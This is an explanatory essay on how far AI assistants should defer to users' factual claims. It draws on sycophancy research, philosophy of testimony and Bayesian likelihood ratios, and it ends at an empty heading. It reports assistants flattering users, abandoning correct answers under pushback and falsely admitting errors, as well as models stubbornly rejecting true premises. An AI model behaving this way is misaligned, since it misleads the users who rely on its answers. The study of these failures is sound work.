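# Calibrating AI deference to how reliable users are in different domains

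## What it means for an AI to defer to a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to reply to what users write. Much of what users write consists of statements about their work, their bodies and their legal troubles. Some of these statements are wrong, and the model usually cannot check them. Deference means giving weight to a statement because a particular person made it, beyond any reasons that person offered. How much deference a model should show, and to whom, is an unsettled design question.

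A software developer asks a model to tidy up a function and mentions that no other code ever passes it a null value (a marker for missing data, which crashes many programs that expect real data). A patient asks a model which over-the-counter cream to buy for her yeast infection. A model tells a tenant who is behind on rent that an eviction could come within weeks, and the tenant objects that landlords can't evict anyone in winter.

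These statements should not all count equally. The developer probably knows the code, but other programmers may call a function from places the developer never thought of. The patient knows exactly how she feels but may be guessing at the cause. Whether the tenant is right depends on the country. French law postpones evictions of tenants from 1 November to 31 March, with exceptions such as squatters, according to *When does the winter break apply?* on Service-Public, the government's information site. For the United States, FindLaw's *Can Landlords Evict Tenants During Cold Weather?* (2017) describes the same rule as a popular myth among renters. Canadians have the myth too, and Jackie Marchildon, debunking it for HuffPost Canada, admitted to having believed it.

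### Claims, preferences and instructions

A claim is a statement of fact by the user, whatever form it takes. The developer asserts one directly, the patient includes one in her question, and the tenant raises one as an objection to what the model has just said.

Deference is only the weight a model gives a user's statement apart from the reasons the user offers for it. If a developer says that a function is never passed a null and pastes in every line that calls it, the model can read those lines and find no nulls. It is then relying on the code and hardly on the developer, though it still has to take the developer's word that the list is complete. If the developer offers only the statement, any weight the model gives it is deference.

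Whether that weight is sensible depends partly on the domain base rate, which is the share of users' claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. If 90 of every 100 developers who say this sort of thing about nulls are right, the base rate for that kind of claim is 90 percent. The rate depends on how broadly the kind of claim is defined. It could cover claims about code in general, claims about nulls, or only claims about nulls from people who wrote the function themselves.

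Much of what users say is not a factual claim. "Don't add a null check" is an instruction, and "I'd rather not see a doctor about this" is a preference. Users have an authority over their instructions and preferences that nobody has over facts. A model can leave out the check because the developer told it to without accepting any claim about nulls. People often combine an instruction with a claim, as in "skip the check, it never gets a null", and a model can follow the instruction while openly doubting the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, builds this distinction into its grading. It sorts users' statements under seven labels, with separate ones for matters of faith or value and for personal experiences that no outsider could establish. The patient's itching would fall under the label for personal experiences,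 but "yeast infection" is a diagnosis and could be wrong.

### Believing, asserting and acting

A model can believe a user's claim, assert it back to them, and act on it. It often does these together, but it doesn't have to.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use "believe" to refer to the probability a model states when asked for one, without assuming anything about inner states behind the number. In that sense, a model believes the developer if, when told that the function never receives a null, it gives that claim a high probability.

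What a model tells a user can differ from its own judgment. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15 famous poems that every assistant in the study could attribute correctly. They then wrote 300 requests for analysis, each crediting one of the poems to the wrong poet. The assistants frequently went along with the misattribution. One that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user did. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar gap in personal disputes. Across seven models, the verdict a model gave the person involved tended to be softer or more agreeable than its independent judgment of the same case.

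On plain factual questions, though, tact may not be the explanation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) showed four frontier models a user's wrong answer and told each model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The wrong answer shifted the models' replies about equally in both conditions. If the models were just humouring the user, it should have swayed them less when only the grader would see the reply. So at least on multiple-choice questions of fact, the user's claim seems to change the model's answer regardless of who will read it.

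Acting on a claim is the easiest of the three to overlook. If a model responds to the patient with a list of antifungal creams, its whole reply assumes that she has a yeast infection without stating it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premise endorsement" for cases where a model builds on a flawed assumption without examining it. A model can also believe a claim without acting on it, and this can be reasonable. It might consider the developer's claim 95 percent likely to be true and still write the null check, because the check adds only one line and a crash could do much more harm. Evidence should determine how strongly a model believes a claim, but its decision to act on the claim should also account for the consequences of being wrong.

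### Two opposite errors

Factual sycophancy is adopting a user's false claim that the model would otherwise have rejected, without evidence that warrants the change. For example, a model might correctly say that the tenant's state has no winter rule, then drop the point as soon as the tenant objects. Agreement alone is not factual sycophancy. Li and colleagues suggest testing for sycophancy more broadly by asking whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different.

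Warranted updating means changing an answer by as much as the evidence available at the time supports. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support the model had when it made the change, since the model doesn't know the correct answer. Suppose the developer shows a year of logs with no nulls, the model drops the check, and a null turns up the following week. The change was reasonable but unlucky. A model that gives in to "are you sure?" and happens to land on the right answer has done worse, even though a test that measures only accuracy would score it higher.

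Stubbornness, the opposite error to sycophancy, is keeping an answer when the user has given good reason to change it. For example, a model is stubborn if it still says winter evictions are legal after a tenant quotes the relevant French statute.

### How the problem came to light

Developers commonly train an assistant in stages. The model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. By 2022, some researchers already suspected that preference training taught models to please people.

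The standard evidence for this suspicion comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They tested five assistants and found that all of them leaned towards the user's view. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the human comparisons of answers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percent, and people also favoured truthful answers. The study twice describes how far a model *should*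 defer as a nuanced question, but does not answer it.

Sycophancy came to wider public attention in April 2025. On the 24th and 25th, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, and its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and relied on good results from trials with a small number of users. Most of the failures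 involved flattery and emotion, such as fuelling a user's anger, rather than matters of fact.

Later work suggests that the 2023 explanation is incomplete. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These models are small, and the result may not hold for an assistant trained on millions of thumbs-up clicks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reexamined the human comparisons. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent (the rest were ties). In a newer collection with raters from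 five countries, the two figures were nearly equal. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Raters may therefore reward a model for agreeing with users who are right, and the model may learn to agree whether or not the user is right.

Meanwhile, people had begun to notice the opposite error, in which a model rejects a user's true premise. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3, which had no internet connection, that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that it accused Karpathy of trickery until it could get online. A more serious case came in January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked about the capture, which a check would have confirmed, ChatGPT replied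 that it hadn't happened, and the search assistant Perplexity suggested that anyone who had heard of it had probably come across misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) adds that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after running a search.

Researchers now try to measure both errors. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, score sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions, because reducing one can increase the other. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to keep its answers in the face of unsupported pushback. On a set of fact-checking questions, it caved about 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when someone supplied good evidence. The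 trade-off may not be inevitable, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that caving and self-correction no longer go together when a model has space to finish its reasoning.

### A word with too many meanings

Papers on AI sycophancy use the word to mean different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by the behaviour each one studied. The most common, studied in 44 papers, was openly giving way on a checkable fact. Only 11 dealt with a model that quietly passes over the user's mistaken premise, as happens if the patient is wrong and the model simply gives her the list of creams. Others used the word for siding with the user's opinions, praising the user's work or soothing the user's feelings (a paper could count under several headings). Because of these differences, the results can't simply be pooled. SycEval, which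 tests whether models abandon factual answers when challenged, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which looks at flattery and indulgence in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

Even for factual questions, researchers use the term "sycophancy" inconsistently. SycEval counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as "progressive" sycophancy, and *FIGS* (2026) objects that this puts correcting an error after a valid challenge under the same label as giving in to pressure. Ye and colleagues describe "progressive" in nearly the opposite way, as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal. They also surveyed 106 experts, about 94 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but individual experts differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophantic. The behaviour they rated most sycophantic was a clear case of factual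 sycophancy, in which the AI switches from a correct to an incorrect position after a user pushes back.

### One level of trust or many

The dispute over terms reflects a disagreement about how much weight a user's unsupported assertion deserves. He et al. give it none. In their tests, user pressure without supporting information never changes which answer counts as correct. Atwell et al. instead argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and they define sycophancy as any shift beyond what that evidence justifies.

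Each view suits different cases. When experimenters write the user's wrong answer for a quiz, that answer is not evidence about the truth, and the model should ignore it. But the developer with the null values may well have spent months working with code the model has never seen. Scores on such quizzes can measure how easily a model gives way, but not how often real users are right.

A model can apply one level of trust to all claims, or it can vary its trust with the kind of claim and the person making it. A single level is easier to train and test, and the model doesn't have to guess who is an expert. But if developers are right about their own code more often than tenants are about housing law, any single level will be too low for the first group or too high for the second. Reliability also varies within a group. One patient who says she has a yeast infection may be a nurse who has seen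 the lab result, while another may have just read a list of symptoms. To treat them differently, the model has to estimate how reliable each patient is, and that estimate can also be wrong.

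## When a person's word is reason enough to believe

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer has to assess a speaker's reliability at all before believing what the speaker says. They use the word "testimony" for every case of learning something from another person's words. A patient who mentions that she finished a course of antibiotics last week is giving testimony, and so is a stranger who tells you the time.

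Reductionists hold that trust in a speaker must rest on independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. They are called reductionists because they think testimony reduces to other sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and inference. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default and needs evidence only to doubt them. Both camps accept that people learn a great deal from each other, but they disagree about what makes this legitimate.

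### Hume and Reid

The reductionist view goes back to David Hume's 1748 essay *Of Miracles*. Hume sees no necessary connection between someone saying a thing and it being true. We trust witnesses because we have found that the facts usually match their reports, so our trust should vary with that experience. Hume asks how consistently a particular kind of report has matched a particular kind of fact, which is very close to asking for the domain base rate. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other should leave us in doubt, while a hundred against one justify fairly strong confidence. Hume also lists reasons to trust a report less, such as when witnesses contradict each other, stand to gain, or insist too forcefully.

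Whether to believe a report also depends on how improbable it is. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thinks the prince reasoned justly, even though he was wrong, because nothing in his experience resembled frost and he needed very strong testimony to accept it. Gemini 3 was in a somewhat similar position when Karpathy told it that the year was 2025. Disbelief was less reasonable in its case, though, because people always use a model after its training data ends, whereas the prince had no reason to expect ice.

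An obvious difficulty for Hume is that nobody has made the observations his argument requires. Most people have never verified their own date of birth, let alone compared a fair sample of reports with the facts. Tony Coady, an Australian philosopher who helped revive the subject in the 1970s, turned this into a dilemma. If "our" experience means the hearer's own, there is far too little of it. If it means everybody's, the hearer knows about it mainly through testimony, so the argument is circular.

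Hume's fellow Scot Thomas Reid had proposed an alternative in 1764. In a passage reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he traces communication to two instincts that fit together: speakers tend to tell the truth, and hearers tend to believe them. Even great liars, he says, tell a hundred truths for each lie. His evidence for the second instinct is that children believe everything until someone deceives them, and experience then teaches them when to withhold belief. If people instead learned to trust by collecting evidence, small children would believe nothing and the most experienced adults would be the most trusting. Reid adds that without a default of trust, most people could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what others tell them.

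This explains how people come to trust, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Later non-reductionists tried to justify that trust. Coady argued that a shared language could not exist unless people mostly used it to say true things, since otherwise nobody could work out what the words meant. Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), as Graham states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018), a person is entitled to accept any intelligible proposition that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks this entitlement needs no support from experience. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), it depends on hearers also being entitled by default to rely on their own understanding of the words and on the rationality of the source. Roughly, rational beings aim at truth, so an intelligible message is a sign of truth until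 something suggests otherwise.

### Fricker's case against gullibility

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) defends a limited form of reductionism. She agrees that nobody could verify testimony in general, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults, and no adult can later check all of it without using any of it. But she argues that hearers only need a reason to trust a particular speaker about a particular statement, and in looking for one they can use everything they already know, including things other people told them. A doctor can have good grounds for believing what a patient says about last week's antibiotics without first establishing that people generally tell the truth.

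This "local" reductionism answers the objection that reductionism demands impossible checks. It also weakens an anti-reductionist complaint, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, that reductionists imagine a solitary knower who must personally endorse every report.

Fricker objects that default trust permits gullibility. Everyone knows that speakers lie and make honest mistakes, and that on some subjects false statements are common. If a significant share of statements are false, a hearer can't reasonably infer that one is true merely because someone made it. Patrizio (2024) illustrates the worry with Fred, who believes everything anyone tells him, whatever the circumstances. Even when Fred happens to be right, his belief doesn't seem justified.

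Non-reductionists can reply that Fred is a caricature, because their default right to trust lapses when the hearer has reason for doubt. Fricker asks whether the hearer must watch for such reasons. If not, the hearer may go on believing uncritically. If so, the hearer is already assessing the speaker, and little remains of the right to trust without assessment. The dilemma is a good one, but it also brings the two positions closer together, because Fricker has defaults of her own.

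Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is sincere if they believe what they say, and competent if what they sincerely say on that subject and occasion would be true. Hearers may presume sincerity as long as they stay alert for signs of insincerity. They may presume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast, or a familiar object in front of them. On subjects where people are often wrong, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. A hearer may therefore presume that the patient is right about her itch, but probably not about her diagnosis. Fricker relies on common sense to tell these subjects apart, but common sense can be mistaken about where people go wrong.

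Fricker is also wary of bare track records. She prefers an explanation of why the speaker said what they did, and thinks it should override the track record where the two conflict. Suppose a developer has made 20 claims about nulls in her own functions and been right about 19. If she now makes the same claim about another team's code, her record gives us little reason to believe her, since it came from her familiarity with code she wrote. A domain base rate has the same weakness, because it measures how often people are right without identifying what makes them right.

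She also recommends that when a claim sounds incredible, the hearer judge the speaker's reliability beforehand and then weigh it against the other evidence about the claim. A hearer who judges the speaker less reliable because the claim is incredible, and then also counts the incredibility against the claim, would count the same thing twice.

The weakest part of Fricker's account is the monitoring. She assumes that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) reviews psychological research on detecting deception and concludes that people who monitor speakers do no better than people who trust them blindly. This is a serious problem for her claims about sincerity. It matters less for competence, because she already accepts that honest mistakes are hard to detect from a speaker's manner and that judging competence takes background knowledge.

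### Requiring something of both sides

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) criticises reductionists for focusing almost entirely on the hearer's reasons and non-reductionists for focusing almost entirely on the speaker's reliability. In Lackey's view, the speaker's statement has to be reliable and the hearer needs some positive reason to accept it.

Lackey defends the hearer's half with the example of a diary, apparently in English, that an alien drops in the woods. The entries happen to be accurate. The person who finds the diary has no particular reason to doubt it, but also has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or use English words as we do. Default trust would permit believing it, but Lackey thinks that would be irrational. The speaker's half is easier to justify. However good your reasons for trusting a friend, you don't gain knowledge from what they tell you if they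 are guessing this time.

Lackey judges reliability by the statement, which may differ from what the speaker believes. In another of her cases, a schoolteacher privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the curriculum requires it, and her pupils learn something she doesn't know. Similarly, a model can learn from a lab result that a user copies out without understanding, even if the user's own medical opinions are unreliable.

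Small children are a difficulty here too, because they seem to learn from their parents without having reasons to trust them. Lackey answers that a child too young to have reasons for trust is also too young to recognise reasons for doubt, so non-reductionists are no better off. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, finds that hybrid views still suffer in various ways from the problems that prompted them. A model controls only its own part as the hearer, so it can have good reason to believe a developer who turns out to have been guessing.

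### Trusting people while watching them

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation and work alongside trust. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we also track where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

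Some experiments suggested that people believe a statement before they scrutinize it. Daniel Gilbert's group showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted the participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When another team used statements whose falsity would matter, such as one about whether Patrick is a good father, participants no longer accepted them automatically.

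On this account, hearers judge a speaker's competence separately from the speaker's honesty or goodwill. Joan may be a good judge of Japanese prints but not the person to ask about one she is selling. Even three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who mean well and informants who have been accurate before. Hearers also check what a speaker says against their own beliefs. If someone they trust contradicts something they firmly believe, they have to either trust that person less or hold the belief less firmly.

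Ideally, people would adjust their trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of mental effort and people often settle for a general impression. People form these impressions quickly. In one experiment, trustworthiness ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, so the impressions were consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

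### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what it means to defer to someone you trust. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the preemption view in the 1980s, mainly for authorities that tell people what to do. When two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator, the ruling replaces the reasons they were arguing from. The arbitrator has already considered those reasons, so a party who weighs them again alongside the ruling counts them twice. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends the idea to belief. If you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out yourself, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons for and against it.

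On the total-evidence view, which Lackey and others defend, an authority's word is one more piece of evidence, although it may outweigh everything else. Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless when a trusted adviser says something outrageous, because they have set aside the beliefs that would show them it was outrageous. Defenders of preemption can reply that these beliefs still count as evidence about whether the adviser is an authority. The reply helps, but it restores much of the influence of the hearer's own reasons.

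In an invented example, an authority answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a hearer answers 700 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 340 questions, and the authority will be right on about 270 of those. A hearer who always adopts the authority's answer therefore does better than one who sometimes insists on their own, as the preemption view predicts. But a hearer who has discarded their own reasons will be 90 percent confident every time, even though the authority is right about 95 percent of the time when the two agree and 79 percent of the time when they disagree. The total-evidence view accounts for this difference. It also allows for the occasional question on which the hearer has decisive evidence and should overrule the authority.

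Now suppose the hearer is the one who gets 900 right. The speaker is no authority for this hearer, so on the preemption view the speaker's word doesn't replace the hearer's own reasons, and the view leaves open whether it should count. On the total-evidence view, the hearer should keep their own answer but lower their confidence from 90 percent to 79 percent when the speaker disagrees. Sometimes that drop will make checking worthwhile. If the speaker is right only half the time, disagreement should not change the hearer's confidence.

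Neither Raz nor Zagzebski had chatbots in mind, and a chatbot's user may know more than the model about one part of a message and less about another. The patient is the authority on her itching, so her report should replace any guess the model has made about it. The model may well know more about what causes such itching, and the total-evidence view better explains why it should then give her opinion some weight without adopting it. Raz's original idea fits instructions, such as the developer's order to leave out the null check, better than facts.

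### When the hearer is a model

Most of these arguments are about a human listener with one lifetime of experience. Applying them to a model that talks to millions of people is an extrapolation, and it is more justified for some arguments than for others.

The objection that such checks are impossible is much weaker for a company that runs an assistant. Reid's thousandth describes how much one person can investigate, but a company could sample developers' claims about nulls, compare them with the code and count the errors. This wouldn't verify testimony as a whole. A language model is even less able to do that than a child, because it has learned nearly everything from text that people wrote, while a child can at least look around. But Fricker asks only for local evidence, and a company could collect far more of that than any individual. Nobody can audit whether a patient itches, so claims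 like hers still require some form of default trust.

Where error rates are known, the two camps nearly agree. Suppose an audit found that a third of the people who diagnose their own infection are wrong. A reductionist would use that figure to decide how far to trust the next person. Burge could count it among the stronger reasons that cancel the entitlement to believe. They would still disagree about the many kinds of claim that nobody has audited. Burge would accept such claims by default, while Fricker would first ask whether people are nearly always right about that sort of thing.

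Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty a bigger problem than incompetence. They reason that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people. That premise does not carry over to models and their users, because they are different groups and make different mistakes. A model may be far better informed than a tenant about housing law, and far worse informed than a developer about the developer's own codebase. Most users also have little reason to lie to an assistant whose help they want. For ordinary factual claims, then, incompetence is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty.

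Dishonesty matters more when a claim gets someone information that the model would otherwise withhold, such as when a person says she is a nurse to get dosage advice. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because hearers are on their guard. If this holds for chatbots, a rate of honest claims measured while a model was sceptical could fall once the model started to rely on it, because more people would falsely claim to be nurses after hearing that the claim worked.

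Sperber and colleagues warn that a widely shared belief is good evidence only if people arrived at it independently. Ten thousand tenants who say that landlords can't evict anyone in winter may all be repeating the same rumour. A model that talks to millions of people and learns from how often they say something would count that rumour as ten thousand confirmations. An audit has to check users' claims against the law or the code, because comparing them with other users' claims would only measure how far the rumour had spread.

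People fall back on general impressions because adjusting trust topic by topic is tiring, but a model could apply a different rate to each topic with little extra effort once someone had measured the rates. A model that reads only text can't see a speaker's face or hear hesitation, but if Michaelian is right, those cues wouldn't help it much.

A bad rule can also do more harm in a model than in one gullible person, because the model can repeat the same mistake with everyone who makes a certain kind of claim. Distrust harms people too, and philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone too little credit. Relying on a low base rate isn't prejudice, but it can still lead a model to doubt a patient who has her lab result in front of her. Fricker would have the hearer find out how the speaker came to know, which the model could do by asking.

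## Calculating how far a claim should move the model

Suppose an audit finds that people often misdiagnose their own infections. A model given this finding still has to calculate how much to change its estimate when a patient names a diagnosis. Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

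### Deriving the rule

Call the user's claim A. Before the user speaks, the model gives A some probability, its prior. The user could then come to say A in two ways. Either A is true and the user says so, or A is false and the user says it anyway. The probability of the first is the prior multiplied by the chance that the user says A if it is true. The probability of the second is the chance that A is false multiplied by the chance that the user says A if it is false. Once the user has said A, one of the two must have happened, and dividing the first by the second gives the new odds:

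posterior odds = prior odds × [P(user says A if A is true) / P(user says A if A is false)]

The prior odds are the model's prior expressed as odds, and the posterior odds are its odds after it takes the claim into account. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the user is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Atwell and colleagues test language models against this rule.

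Medical researchers already measure the two quantities needed to calculate the ratio. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who correctly report having it, and specificity is the share of people without it who correctly report not having it. The ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 chance of having a yeast infection, and she then says she has one. *Accuracy of self-diagnosis in conditions commonly managed in primary care* (McLellan, Heneghan and colleagues, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 0.18 and a specificity of 0.89 for women using a self-diagnosis kit. The ratio is therefore 0.18/0.11, or about 1.6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.41 and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.29.

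For people who diagnose HIV with a home test, the same review gives a sensitivity of 0.928 and a specificity of 0.998. The ratio is 0.928/0.002, or 464, which would raise a probability of 0.2 to about 0.99. Most of the difference from the yeast infection ratio comes from false alarms, which are 55 times rarer, while sensitivity is only about five times higher.

The prior still matters even when the likelihood ratio is this large. If the model had given the person only a one in a thousand chance of having HIV, the same positive report would raise that probability to about 0.32. How to act on that probability also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

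### Questions with several possible answers

Often a user picks one answer out of many. A program crashes, the fault could lie in any of four functions, and the developer names one of them. Suppose she finds the right function with probability q, whichever one it is, and that when she is wrong she is equally likely to name any of the others. With n functions, her chance of naming one particular wrong function is (1 − q)/(n − 1), so

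likelihood ratio = q(n − 1)/(1 − q)

If she is right 70 percent of the time, the ratio is 7 with four functions but only about 2.3 with two. The ratio is higher with four because she has more ways of being wrong, so she is less likely to give this particular answer by mistake.

Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), worked through this problem with a witness who reports which numbered ticket was drawn from an urn. If every ticket was equally likely to be drawn and the witness's errors are spread evenly over the other tickets, the probability that the report is true equals the witness's accuracy, however many tickets the urn held. For example, if a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports ticket 79 out of a thousand, the report is 90 percent likely to be true.

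Laplace then changed the urn to hold 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports that the white ball was drawn. This draw was as improbable beforehand as ticket 79, and the witness is equally accurate, but by Laplace's formula the report has less than a 1 percent chance of being true. Nearly all the balls are black, and misreading any of them produces a report of white, whereas a misread ticket could be reported as any of 999 wrong numbers.

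How far a claim should move the model therefore depends on how improbable the claim is, how often the speaker is right, and how easily a mistaken speaker would have made that particular claim. A developer who blames line 412 of a thousand-line file resembles the witness with the ticket, since a mistaken developer would probably have named some other line. A patient who reports having a famous but very rare disease is closer to the witness with the white ball, since a mistaken patient could easily name the same disease.

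Laplace knew that errors rarely spread evenly. He noted that a witness more easily confuses tickets that look alike, and that a liar may have a motive for choosing one ticket over another. Popular misconceptions also concentrate errors on particular answers, so the formula overstates the evidence for answers that mistaken people often give. Suppose that when developers blame the wrong one of the four functions, 80 percent of them choose the oldest, because everybody dislikes it. If the developer names that function, the ratio is 0.7/(0.3 × 0.8), or about 2.9, instead of 7.

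### Why a 90 percent success rate is not a ratio of 9

Suppose a company audits developers' claims about nulls and finds that 90 of every 100 are true. This domain base rate is the probability that a claim is true once a developer has made it, so it already includes how plausible such claims were to begin with. Developers may be right so often mainly because functions seldom receive nulls. The model therefore shouldn't convert the 90 percent into a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

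The prior odds have to be divided out to isolate the effect of the developers' claims. If the model, reading the same code without the developers' comments, would have given those claims a probability of 0.8 on average, the odds were about 4 before the developers spoke and 9 afterwards. Their word therefore multiplied the odds by (0.9/0.1)/(0.8/0.2), or 2.25.

The choice matters most for claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The table compares three ways of using the audit for a new claim in the same domain.

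| Model's prior for the new claim | Adopt 0.90 every time | Multiply the odds by 9 | Multiply the odds by 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A ratio of 9 would be correct only if the audited claims had been as likely to be true as false beforehand. With the proper ratio, the model still rates the developer's claim in the first row as probably wrong, even though developers in general are right nine times out of ten.

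Claims from users with a high success rate can therefore be very weak evidence. If the model would have given the audited claims a probability of 0.9 without hearing from anybody, the ratio is 1 and the developers' word adds nothing. If users in another domain are right only 60 percent of the time, but about claims to which the model would have given a probability of 0.1, their ratio is 13.5. A model that ranked domains by how often users are right would defer more to the developers, even though only the second group's claims provide information the model lacks.

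The conversion is exact if every claim in the audit had the same prior, the same likelihood ratio applies to all of them, and the model's priors are calibrated. Calibrated means that of all the statements to which the model gives 0.8, including those no developer ever mentions, 80 percent are true. Otherwise the conversion is an approximation. Suppose the model was correctly certain of half the claims and gave the other half a prior of 0.6. The average prior is still 0.8, but a 90 percent success rate overall means that 80 percent of the doubtful half were true. The likelihood ratio for that half is (0.8/0.2)/(0.6/0.4), or about 2.7.

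Poor calibration can be more misleading than uneven priors. If statements the model rates at 0.8 are true 90 percent of the time whether or not a developer makes them, a developer's claim adds no information. The factor of 2.25, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, only corrects the model's underconfidence. A company that used it to measure developers' knowledge would get wrong results as soon as it retrained the model.

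A company could instead measure the ratio directly. To learn how often people make the claim when it is false, it has to include people who could have made the claim and didn't, so auditing only the claims people happen to make isn't enough. Diagnostic studies do this by testing everyone who takes part, including those who think they are healthy. For nulls, the company could pick functions at random, ask their developers whether each one ever receives a null, and then check.

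### When the user and the model share a mistake

The calculation so far treats the user's claim as new evidence. Strictly, the likelihood ratio should describe how users behave given everything that has already shaped the model's prior. Multiplying the prior odds by an ordinary ratio is correct only if the user's errors are independent of the model's, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing the model's prior doesn't help predict what the user will say.

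A tenant and a model may both have learned about winter evictions from the same web pages. Suppose tenants assert 80 percent of the true claims of this sort and 20 percent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a model that already gives the winter rule a probability of 0.7 would rise to 0.90. But if the model leans that way because of a widespread myth, tenants will have heard the myth too, and they might repeat 60 percent of the false claims that the model finds plausible. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and the model should rise only to 0.76.

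An example in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* shows how much stronger matching reports are as evidence when they are independent. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten, another seven times in ten, and both report that ticket 2 was drawn from an urn of 100. Two people making up numbers separately would seldom pick the same one, so the probability that the report is true is 2,079/2,080. Laplace assumes that the witnesses have no secret agreement. If they had one, and always named the same ticket when they both lied, the probability would drop to 21/22, and they would be nearly a hundred times more likely to be wrong. A shared myth has the same effect, because people who believe it make the same error without having agreed to.

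This makes agreement between a user and a model weaker evidence than it looks, particularly on topics where both depend on popular writing. The problem is smaller when the developer describes private code that was never in the model's training data. She can still be wrong, but her error probably has a different source from the model's.

### When nobody knows how reliable the speaker is

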